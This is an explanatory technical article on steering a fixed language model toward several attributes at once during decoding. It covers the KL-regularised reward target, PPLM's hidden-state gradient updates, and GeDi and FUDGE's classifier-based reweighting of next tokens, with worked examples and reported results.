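# Combining several attribute rewards while a language model generates text

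## What it means to steer a fixed model toward several attributes

Decoding-time steering controls the text that a language model generates without retraining the model. The model's weights stay fixed, and a separate component shifts the odds of each next word, or picks among alternatives, during generation. The main advantage is avoiding the expense of fine-tuning a large model for each new requirement, since requirements differ between users. Users also often have more than one. A person who asks a chatbot about a medicine may want an answer that is helpful, harmless and brief, but the briefest answer may leave out the warning. The difficulty is meeting several requirements at once, in proportions that the user sets.

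The *base model* is the language model whose weights stay fixed. An *attribute* is a property that someone wants in its text, such as a topic, positive sentiment or harmlessness. A *controller* is any separate component, usually a classifier or another neural network, that steers the base model toward one or more attributes.

### One token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the prompt and the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With only two candidate tokens and logits of 2 and 1, the probabilities come out at 73% and 27%. The decoding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product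 of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before that token, and $T$ is the response's length. A *policy* is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (for "reference") is the base model's policy.

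*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standard options for picking the next token. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable, and a temperature setting makes the draw more or less random. None of these options measures whether the text is polite or on topic. A controller supplies that information, and it can act at several points.

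The earliest place to steer is inside the network. The final layer turns a vector of activations, the hidden state $h_t$, into logits by computing $Wh_t+b$. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a steering vector $u_t$ at each position, so that the next-token distribution becomes $\text{softmax}(W(h_t+u_t)+b)$. The method finds the vectors separately for each prompt by sampling responses, scoring them, and moving the vectors toward whatever scored well. Two vectors of the same length can have very different effects on the text, so the method penalises the estimated change in token probabilities rather than the size of the vector.

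A controller can also leave the network unchanged and edit its output logits. Adding 1 to the lower logit in the example above makes the two tokens equally likely. The oldest version of this idea, weighted decoding, uses hand-made features of words. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a chatbot by adding a weighted sum of features to each candidate word's log-probability: how rare the word is, whether it repeats an earlier phrase, and how close its meaning is to the other speaker's last remark. In one exchange, the other speaker is studying law. With the rarity weight at 0, the bot answered that this sounded like a lot of fun, and at 3 it also asked how long the person had been studying. At 7 it produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced mostly scraps of other languages.

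The controller can also score longer pieces of text, by sampling several continuations and keeping the best one. This is called *best-of-K* sampling when the continuations are $K$ complete responses, and *blockwise* decoding when they are short stretches of text. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to several objectives, with scorers for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that a user can swap at run time.

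### Rewards, weights and the price of steering

A *reward* is a number that measures how well a finished response meets one objective. For a clear-cut attribute, it can come from a classifier, which might give a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. For less clearly defined goals such as helpfulness, it usually comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer.

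*Preference weights*, $w_1, w_2, \dots$, set how much each objective counts. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the weights add up to 1, so someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about brevity would choose 0.75 and 0.25. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) requires only that no weight is negative.

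No single setting of the weights is right, so researchers usually judge a method over a range of settings. Shi and colleagues, for instance, move the weights on two rewards from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1 and plot the resulting rewards at each of the eleven settings. An average reward of 1.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness is clearly better than an average of 1 on both, but neither of the reward pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) is clearly better than the other. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse, and a method whose frontier lies further out offers the user better trade-offs.

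Steering can also make text less coherent as its probabilities move away from the base model's. The *KL divergence* measures this shift as the average, over text from the steered model, of the logarithm of the steered probability divided by the base probability. Suppose the base model gives two tokens 50% each. Steering them to 60% and 40% produces a divergence of 0.02, and steering them to 90% and 10% produces 0.37. The expected per-token divergences add up over a response, so small shifts at each token can produce a large divergence after several hundred tokens.

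*Perplexity* is a rougher check, aimed at fluency. A language model, often not the one that generated the text, assigns a probability to each token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values count as more fluent. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) computes perplexity with GPT-2 XL and treats it as an imperfect measure, useful alongside human judgement. A text that keeps repeating one sentence can score very well because it is highly predictable.

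### The target that the methods share

An ideal steered model would earn a high weighted reward without straying further from the base model than the reward justifies. As an optimisation problem over policies $\pi$, with $M$ objectives, this reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

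The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

The left side is the probability that the ideal steered model gives to response $y$. The right side combines the base model's probability for the same response with the reward $r_i(x,y)$ for each objective and its weight $w_i$. A larger $\beta$, which must be greater than zero, keeps the text closer to what the base model would have generated and reduces the influence of the rewards. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so to get true probabilities we divide the right side by a normaliser, $Z(x)$, which is its sum over all possible responses. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so only the ratios $w_i/\beta$ matter. Notation varies between papers. Entesari and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $\beta$, and *Probabilistic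 Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the reward by $\beta$, so a large value there means strong steering.

In a toy example of the formula, someone asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, the base model has only three possible answers, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Answer | Base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Target, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Target, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
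|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn it with petrol | 50% | 2 | 0 | 33.0% | 74.3% |
| Treat it at dusk or call pest control | 30% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 53.8% | 24.5% |
| Decline to answer | 20% | 0 | 2 | 13.2% | 1.2% |

Even at equal weights, the petrol answer still has a third of the probability, because the formula changes the odds of each answer but never reduces them to zero. With the same weights, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would raise the pest-control answer's probability to 98%.

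The proof that $\pi^*$ is the optimum is short. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it, following Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Write $R$ for the weighted sum of rewards. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

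The KL term guards against bad reward models and also preserves variety in the responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Fine-tuning on a weighted reward with a KL penalty has the same target as steering a fixed model, but it changes the model's weights. Neither method is guaranteed to reach the target. For example, Entesari and colleagues note that steering vectors can produce only a limited family of distributions, and that $\pi^*$ generally lies outside it.

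### Classifier probabilities as rewards

Much of the earlier work starts from conditional probability instead of rewards. If a classifier $p(a\mid y)$ estimates the probability that text $y$ has attribute $a$, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of texts that have the attribute: multiply the base model's probability for each text by the classifier's. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, built their method, PPLM, on this rule. It aims at the same kind of distribution as the reward formula. To see why, set $r_i=\log p(a_i\mid y)$. The exponential undoes the logarithm, and the steering factor becomes

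$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\log p(a_i\mid y)\Big)=\prod_i p(a_i\mid y)^{\,w_i/\beta}$$

When every $w_i$ equals $\beta$, the exponents are all 1, and the target is the base model multiplied by one classifier probability per attribute. With two attributes at weight 0.5, this happens at $\beta=0.5$. If the attributes are independent given the text, the result is exactly the base model's distribution conditional on both attributes. Larger exponents amount to counting the same evidence more than once. Mireshghallah and colleagues get the same structure by adding weighted scores from separate models, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

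One can also translate rewards into probabilities, though less cleanly. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the base model as a prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as a "pseudo-likelihood", "pseudo" because its value can exceed 1, which a probability cannot. Zhao and colleagues observe that one could divide it by its maximum over all responses, but finding that maximum is generally intractable.

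Log-probabilities and bounded reward scores also behave differently in practice, and the difference matters most when attributes compete. A log-probability can fall without limit, so a nearly absent attribute can almost rule out a text by itself. A text that is 90% likely to be positive but only 1% likely to be on topic gets a combined factor of 0.009, and loses to a text that scores 30% on both, which gets 0.09. Korbak and colleagues describe the limiting case of a dialogue system that must never curse, where responses with a curse word get a factor of zero and all others keep their relative probabilities. With a bounded reward score, enough helpfulness can make up for a lack of harmlessness, as it did in the wasps example at weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

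### Why the target is hard to sample from

Rewards apply to whole responses, but the model generates them token by token. See and colleagues ran into this mismatch when they tried to control how often their chatbot asked questions. Weighted decoding could only promote or discourage individual words such as "how" and "what", and a negative weight on these words also discouraged harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit".

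The correct way to choose the next token follows from the target distribution:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\cdot\mathbb{E}_{y_{>t}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)\,\big|\,x,\,y_{\le t}\big]$$

The second factor is the average of the exponentiated reward over every way the base model might finish the response after this token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to come, this is a sum over about $10^{90}$ endings. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) identifies this sum as the central obstacle for classifier-based control. The obstacle is the same for general rewards.

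The usual remedy is a *value function*, or prefix scorer, which is a model that predicts the finished response's reward from unfinished text. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) examines how good the scorer must be for procedures that can sample next steps from the base model and query the scorer on prefixes. If the only guarantee is that the score changes by at most a factor $L$ per step, some cases with $T$ steps require on the order of $L^{2T/3}$ operations to sample even roughly from the target distribution. For $L=2$ and $T=300$, that is about $10^{60}$ operations.

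The lower bound is much smaller when the scorer is nearly consistent, meaning that the score of each prefix matches the average score of its one-step extensions to within a factor $1+\varepsilon$. It drops to the order of $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$, which is about 7 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 300 steps. When $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, Zhu and Lu prove that sampling takes only polynomial time if it runs many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones. These are worst-case results, on examples built to be hard, and sampling may be easier for ordinary text. The results explain why so much of the research aims to improve the look-ahead, since a controller that follows a single response token by token cannot later correct the scorer's errors.

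Weng and colleagues avoid training a look-ahead model for each attribute by approximating the base model once with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model. If the classifier is a product of per-token weights, the sum over endings can be computed exactly and efficiently under this simpler model. A new attribute then needs only a small classifier, which takes seconds to train, and for several attributes the method multiplies their look-ahead factors. The method therefore approximates the language model instead of the attribute, and it requires the classifier to have this crude form.

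The main families differ chiefly in how they handle this look-ahead. Weighted decoding predates 2019 and includes *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2018), which combines several discriminators. It gave way to PPLM, which takes gradient steps on hidden states, and then to GeDi and FUDGE, which reweight next tokens using attribute predictions from unfinished text. From 2023 the emphasis shifted to rewards. Controlled decoding learns value functions, while multi-objective decoding mixes the predictions of policies already tuned for one reward each. GenARM and its successors PARM and *UniARM* (2026) use autoregressive reward models, which express a reward as a sum of token log-probabilities and so score every possible next token in one pass.

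## Pushing hidden states with attribute gradients: PPLM

Weighted decoding edits the scores of candidate words after the network has computed them, whereas PPLM alters the network's stored record of the text so far, which changes the scores it computes. Dathathri and colleagues, mostly at Uber, built PPLM in 2019 to steer GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 345 million parameters. Other methods have since replaced it, but many of them kept the practice it established of plugging small attribute models into a large language model that stays fixed.

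### One token, several updates

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that stores a key vector and a value vector for every past token in every layer. Earlier text can influence later tokens only through these stored vectors. PPLM adjusts the whole collection, $H_t$, using the following steps for each new token.

1. The base model processes the latest token and outputs next-token probabilities (a forward pass).
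2. An attribute model uses this output to estimate $\log p(a\mid x)$, the log-probability that the text has attribute $a$.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the keys and values. The gradient is the direction of change that raises the log-probability fastest.
4. PPLM takes a small step in that direction and adds it to a running total, $\Delta H_t$. It then repeats the cycle from the shifted state, making 3 to 10 updates in all.
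5. The base model runs once more, using $H_t+\Delta H_t$, and PPLM samples a token from the new probabilities.

The altered keys and values carry over to the next token, so the text drifts toward the attribute gradually. Each update follows this rule:

$$\Delta H_t\leftarrow\Delta H_t+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|^{\gamma}},\qquad g=\nabla_{\Delta H_t}\log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)$$

The step size $\alpha$ scales each PPLM update, and the exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the gradient's length affects the update. At $\gamma=1$ the division removes the length, and every update moves each layer by exactly $\alpha$. Dathathri and colleagues used that setting for sentiment, with ten updates and a step size of 0.03. For topics they used three updates, a step size of 0.01 and $\gamma=1.5$, and divided by the largest gradient length so far in the passage. A topic word needs to appear somewhere in the passage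 but not at every position, and this version takes smaller steps where such a word is unlikely.

Too large a step size ruins the text. When PPLM steered the prompt "The potato" toward science, a step size of 0.001 gave an ordinary description of the plant, and 0.01 brought in researchers from Johns Hopkins University. At 0.1, the text began repeating the word "experiment" and continued until the passage ended. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens reduced this kind of repetition.

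### Word lists and one-layer classifiers

The simplest attribute model is a bag of words, a list such as "planet", "galaxy" and "orbit" for the topic of space. Its score is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is on the list. If the listed words' probabilities add up to 1.5%, the score is log 0.015. This model needs no training. It also promotes related words outside the list. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the bag.

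One weakness of the score is that the most probable word on the list receives the largest share of the push. *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a reproduction study, tested a list containing "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the generated text was about sport. Giving the rarer words extra weight moved the text closer to technical subjects.

Sentiment is harder to capture with a word list, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier, with about 1,000 parameters per class, on the average of the base model's hidden states. The classifier has to score the next token before it is chosen, so PPLM feeds the base model a blend of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and scores the result. This looks only one token ahead, whereas the ideal rule for choosing a token averages over every possible ending.

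### Adding the gradients of several attributes

With several attributes, the log-probabilities add up, and so do their gradients:

$$g=\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_{\Delta H_t}\log p(a_i\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)$$

Dathathri and colleagues describe the separate strengths, $w_i$, as control knobs. An adapted copy of Uber AI's code instead adds the losses of all the bags and the classifier with equal weight, then runs one backward pass with one step size. An attribute with a steeper gradient therefore counts for more, regardless of which attribute the user wants to emphasize. When a user combines a bag with a classifier, the program prints the warning "This is not optimized."

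In the paper's samples, steering toward politics and positive sentiment produced a passage introducing "popular and influential works", the first of them on women's political participation. Politics with negative sentiment produced a passage about governments that lost power after the 2008 economic crisis. Combining a topic with a tone is relatively easy, since a sentence about politics can be cheerful or gloomy, but combining several topics is harder. A sample steered toward winter, politics, kitchens and positive sentiment opens with Vladimir Putin signing a law on state oil companies, then switches without transition to a recommendation of frozen food. Madotto, Molino and Liu (2019), in *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*, acknowledge that the text becomes somewhat less coherent when the model has to merge topics.

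### When gradients conflict

Suppose two attributes have gradients of length 1 and are given equal strength. If the gradients are at right angles, a small step along one leaves the other attribute roughly unchanged, and a step along their sum raises both. If they are 120 degrees apart, each attribute gains half of what it would have gained alone, because the other gradient undoes the rest. If they are exactly opposite, they cancel and neither attribute changes.

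Unequal strengths can make the result worse. With the same 120-degree angle and strengths of 0.75 and 0.25, the first attribute changes by 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625, and the second by 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125. The user asked for a little of the second attribute but gets less of it than the base model would have given without steering.

Normalisation can hide the conflict between attributes. Two gradients of equal length that point 170 degrees apart almost cancel, but at $\gamma=1$ PPLM rescales their sum to length $\alpha$. Each attribute then gains about 9% of what it would gain from a step of the same length along its own gradient. The hidden states still move the full distance, which may make the text less fluent.

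Bags of words compete even when their topics are compatible, because few tokens belong to both lists. For two lists with no words in common, the sum of their log-probabilities is highest when each list has half of the total probability. That leaves no probability for words outside the lists, such as "the", so something else has to keep the text grammatical.

Gradients that point in similar directions cause no such loss in this calculation, but similar directions can be a problem for methods that add a fixed vector for each attribute. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding two vectors works when they are nearly perpendicular and becomes less reliable as they grow more similar.

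### Two safeguards and a ranking step

Unconstrained updates toward positive sentiment can produce strings like "great great great great great", as Madotto and colleagues note. PPLM has two defences. One adds a penalty to each update, equal to 0.01 times the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions. This penalty is weak. If PPLM could reach any distribution and fully optimised a bag-of-words objective with the penalty included, it would put nearly all the probability on the listed words. Much of the protection must therefore come from taking only a few short steps.

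The other safeguard acts after the updates. PPLM samples from a weighted geometric mean of the steered distribution, $\tilde p$, and the unsteered one, $p$:

$$x_{t+1}\sim\frac{1}{Z}\;\tilde p_{t+1}^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\;p_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

Here $Z$ is a normaliser. An exponent $\gamma_{gm}$ of 1 uses the steered distribution alone, and 0 restores the base model. Values from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. If steering has raised a word's probability from 0.1% to 10%, an exponent of 0.9 lowers it to 6.3% before normalisation, and 0.8 lowers it to 4%.

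PPLM can also rank its outputs, which needs no gradients. It generates ten passages, discards the repetitive ones and keeps those with the highest scores from the attribute model. Apart from the repetition filter, this is close to the best-of-K sampling described earlier.

### What the gradients contributed

Ranking alone might have explained PPLM's success, so Dathathri and colleagues tested gradient updates and ranking separately and together. For topics, they generated 420 passages per variant from seven word lists and 20 opening phrases. For sentiment, they generated 90 passages per variant from 15 opening phrases. Human annotators judged whether each passage had the target attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

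| Variant | On topic | Fluency, topic test | Correct sentiment | Fluency, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradients and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, most of the improvement came from the gradients, because unsteered GPT-2 seldom wrote about the requested topic and so produced few on-topic samples to select by ranking. For sentiment, ranking and gradients helped about equally on average, and together they did far better than either alone. But gradients alone raised the success rate from 3.7% to 41.5% for positive text and only from 34.8% to 37.8% for negative text. For a clickbait style, gradients alone lowered the success rate from 36.3% to 33.3%, while gradients and ranking together raised it to 60.7%.

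In the sentiment test, perplexity did not reflect a loss of fluency that human raters noticed. Gradients alone lowered the human fluency rating by three quarters of a point, but average perplexity stayed at about 42. An external sentiment classifier ranked the variants in roughly the same order as the annotators did, with smaller gaps between them. Its scores were 52.2% for unsteered GPT-2 and 78.8% for gradients with ranking.

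PPLM also performed comparably to CTRL, a much larger model with 1.6 billion parameters that learned to follow about 50 control codes during training. PPLM scored higher on topic (56.0% against 50.0%) but lower on sentiment (70.0% against 76.7%). Weighted decoding did worse than PPLM on both topic (35.7% against 47.8%) and sentiment (18.9% against 61.1%). Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing hidden states works better than reweighting the output, but their comparison is inconclusive because they considered this version of weighted decoding a weak baseline. For topics, it multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11.

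In a test of toxicity, PPLM used the gradient of a toxicity classifier to steer the text away from toxic content. With prompts designed to provoke racist output, the share of toxic passages fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With three ordinary prompts naming ethnic or religious groups, tested on 50 passages each, the changes were small and not statistically significant.

All these measurements concern one attribute at a time. For combinations of two, three or four attributes, the paper offers only selected samples, with no success rates or fluency ratings. It therefore provides no evidence that setting one attribute's strength twice as high as another's produces the corresponding balance in the text. Other researchers later measured PPLM with three attributes at once.

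### Why gradient steering gave way

PPLM was hard to tune. ICLR Blog Track ran the released code with the same prompt, "The potato", and a list of military words. At the default settings, only one of three passages contained a military word. After tuning, all three did, but the words had no real connection to potatoes. In a search over 400 combinations of settings, those that favoured low perplexity also tended to make the text more repetitive. Prompts also steered the text better than word lists did. A list of 50 machine-learning terms failed to produce text about machine learning, but the opening sentence "The model is trained on the Iris dataset" produced it without any list.

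The procedure is also slow, since every token requires several forward and backward passes through the language model. *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021) avoided gradient updates during conversation by training a small add-on module, called an adapter, for each attribute. The adapters were trained on responses that PPLM had generated to 1,000 dialogue histories, and each added less than 1.5% to the model's parameters. GeDi and FUDGE dropped gradients through the language model altogether.

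Prompting a model trained to follow instructions is a simpler alternative to PPLM. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) asked human raters to score positive sentiment from 1 to 10. Text from an instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 8.11 when the model was told to be positive and 7.49 when FUDGE steered it. They did not test PPLM. They tried MuCoLA, another gradient-based method, but their implementation rarely produced fluent text with GPT-2.

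Later work has used gradients with less computation. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) trains one small classifier to recognise all the attributes from the activations at a chosen layer. The gradient passes only through this classifier, so the language model needs no backward pass. On models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and up to three target styles at once, the method beat or tied two approaches that average separate steering vectors. The main score came from a second classifier on the model's activations. When a language model judged the text in 15 cases with large differences, it agreed with that score about which method was better in 10. Large step sizes combined with repeated updates still degraded the text, as they had in PPLM.

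The steering vectors of Entesari and colleagues also avoid that backward pass, because they act after the last transformer layer. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, penalising changes in token probabilities reduced the measured divergence from 162 to 48 compared with unpenalised steering, while the reward rose slightly, from 9.31 to 9.60. The method requires repeated sampling, with 256 responses per prompt in that test, and the experiments optimise only one reward at a time.

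## Reweighting the next token with classifiers: GeDi and FUDGE

Like weighted decoding, GeDi and FUDGE change only the base model's output probabilities. Weighted decoding gave listed words a fixed bonus, while GeDi and FUDGE base the bonus on a prediction of how likely the text is to have the attribute if a given token comes next. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) gets this prediction by comparing two sets of probabilities from a small language model. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) gets it from a classifier trained on unfinished texts.

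### Bayes' rule for one token

Suppose a classifier can estimate $p(a\mid x,y_{\le t})$, the probability that the finished text will have attribute $a$, given the prompt and the first $t$ tokens. Bayes' rule then gives the next-token probabilities of a model that always produces the attribute:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;p(a\mid x,y_{\le t})}{p(a\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

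The denominator is the probability of the attribute before the choice of token. It is the same for every candidate, so the decoding program can ignore it, multiply the two terms in the numerator and rescale the products to add up to 1:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;p(a\mid x,y_{\le t})$$

This is a special case of the ideal token rule given earlier, with the attribute's log-probability as the reward and $\beta$ as the weight. The average over all possible endings then reduces to the probability that the finished text will have the attribute.

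With several attributes, the classifier term becomes the joint probability of all of them. Training one classifier per combination soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations. The usual shortcut is to train one classifier per attribute and add their log-probabilities:

$$\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},a_1,\dots,a_m)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(a_i\mid x,y_{\le t})+\text{constant}$$

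The sum is exact only if the attributes are independent given the text so far. For any prefix, finding out that the finished text will be polite must not change the odds that it will be brief. If half of the likely endings are polite and long and the other half are rude and brief, each attribute has a 50% chance and the product is 25%, but no ending is both polite and brief. Weng and colleagues need only a weaker condition, independence given the finished text, when they merge two classifiers into one by multiplying their per-token weights and then look ahead with the merged classifier.

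In a made-up example, a user wants a hotel review that is both enthusiastic and formal. The review begins "The room was", and there are three candidates for the next token.

| Next token | Base model | Enthusiastic | Formal | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| okay | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.28 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.56 |
| superb | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.036 | 0.17 |

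The products add up to 0.216, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. "Good" has the highest probability because all three of its factors are reasonably high. With the formality classifier alone, "okay" would have remained the most likely token, at 0.52 against 0.41 for "good".

Giving the enthusiasm scores an exponent of 2 doubles their weight, which raises "superb" from 0.17 to 0.31 and lowers "okay" to 0.11. Yang and Klein point out that such exponents depart from Bayes' rule, and did not use them in their poetry experiment.

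### GeDi: classifying the whole vocabulary in two passes

An ordinary classifier reads a text and returns one score. To compare every possible next token, a program would have to run it about 50,000 times per step for GPT-2. GeDi avoids this by using a language model as the classifier. The model is class-conditional, which means that a code at the start of the text determines what kind of text it predicts, such as positive or negative reviews. GeDi runs it twice on the same text, once with the code for the wanted attribute, $a$, and once with the code for its opposite, $\bar a$. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

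$$p(a\mid y_{\le t})=\frac{p(y_{\le t}\mid a)}{p(y_{\le t}\mid a)+p(y_{\le t}\mid\bar a)}$$

Suppose the text so far fits both codes equally well, and the token "delicious" has a probability of 0.4% with the positive code and 0.1% with the negative one. The text including "delicious" is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% likely to be positive. Each pass also gives the probabilities of all the other tokens, so the same calculation can be done for every possible next token without more passes.

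The formula stops being useful in long texts, because evidence from earlier tokens accumulates until the next one hardly affects the result. Suppose each of the first 49 tokens is 1.2 times as likely with the positive code as with the negative one. Token 50 could be a word three times as likely with the positive code, or one three times as likely with the negative code. The classifier barely distinguishes between them, giving the text a 99.996% probability of being positive with the first word and 99.96% with the second.

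Krause and colleagues therefore normalise for length, by taking the $t$-th root of each text's probability before applying Bayes' rule. In the example, the two figures become 55.0% and 53.9%. The difference is still small, so GeDi raises the result to a power, $\omega$:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;p(a\mid y_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

With $\omega=30$, the setting Krause and colleagues used, the positive word gains a factor of 1.8 over the negative one. Without the root, the same exponent would favor it by only about 1%. The root also makes each new word count for less as the text grows, so the steering weakens in long passages unless $\omega$ rises too.

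GeDi then filters the candidates. It ranks all tokens by how strongly they indicate the attribute and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined steered probability reaches at least 20% ($\rho$). It also keeps any other token whose classification probability is above 0.8 ($\tau$), since such a token is unlikely to move the text away from the attribute. All other tokens get a probability of zero. Without the filter, a token to which the base model gives a high probability could still be sampled despite a low classification probability.

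The small model's training also has two parts. A model that learns only to predict text can be a poor classifier, because most of what makes a token likely, such as grammar and subject matter, has little to do with the attribute. Krause and colleagues combine two losses:

$$L=\lambda L_{g}+(1-\lambda)L_{d}$$

The generative loss, $L_g$, is the usual next-token prediction loss, given the correct code. The discriminative loss, $L_d$, penalises the model when Bayes' rule assigns a training text to the wrong class. Lowering $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on classification. This may make the small model worse at writing, but the final text is generated by the base model.

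Krause and colleagues tested GeDi on sentiment, toxicity and four topics, and found it gave stronger control than PPLM and generated text more than 30 times faster. After training on the four topics, it could also steer text toward new topics from a single keyword. In all these experiments, GeDi controlled one attribute at a time. The paper mentions multiplying the classification terms of several GeDi models only as future work, although other researchers later tested this with three attributes. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) calls the method inefficient for combining attributes because it needs a separate language model for each attribute value and must keep them all in memory.

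Evidence about GeDi's fluency is mixed, even when it controls only one attribute. Krause and colleagues found that GeDi made the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 significantly less toxic without hurting the quality of its text. Weng and colleagues, who took most of their baseline results from earlier papers, list a perplexity of 60.03 for GeDi on the smaller GPT-2 Large, compared with 25.57 for the unsteered model.

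### FUDGE: learning from every prefix

FUDGE uses a more conventional classifier but trains it on unfinished texts. If a training set contains the sentence "I would prefer tea" with the label "formal", FUDGE turns it into four examples: "I", "I would", "I would prefer" and the full sentence, all labelled formal. Many informal sentences also begin with "I", so the classifier learns to estimate what share of the texts that begin this way turn out to be formal. This share is the $p(a\mid x,y_{\le t})$ that Bayes' rule requires. A standard classifier learns to judge only complete texts, so *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) rules out off-the-shelf classifiers for this purpose. Controlled decoding later extended the same kind of training from yes-or-no attributes to general rewards.

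The estimate depends on the training texts. Ideally it would average over the endings the base model would write. For poetry and topics, Yang and Klein came close to this by training their predictors on 10 million texts sampled from the base model, GPT-2 Medium. GeDi's class-conditional models also learn from whole texts, so in principle their classifications would be predictions about the finished text too, but length normalisation means they no longer are.

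Yang and Klein also steered a Spanish-to-English translation model toward formal English, this time with a classifier trained on human-written sentences. They assumed that formality was independent of the meaning of the Spanish source. The average formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 16.98 to 17.96. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style-transfer model raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.87, because the rewriting lost much of the original meaning.

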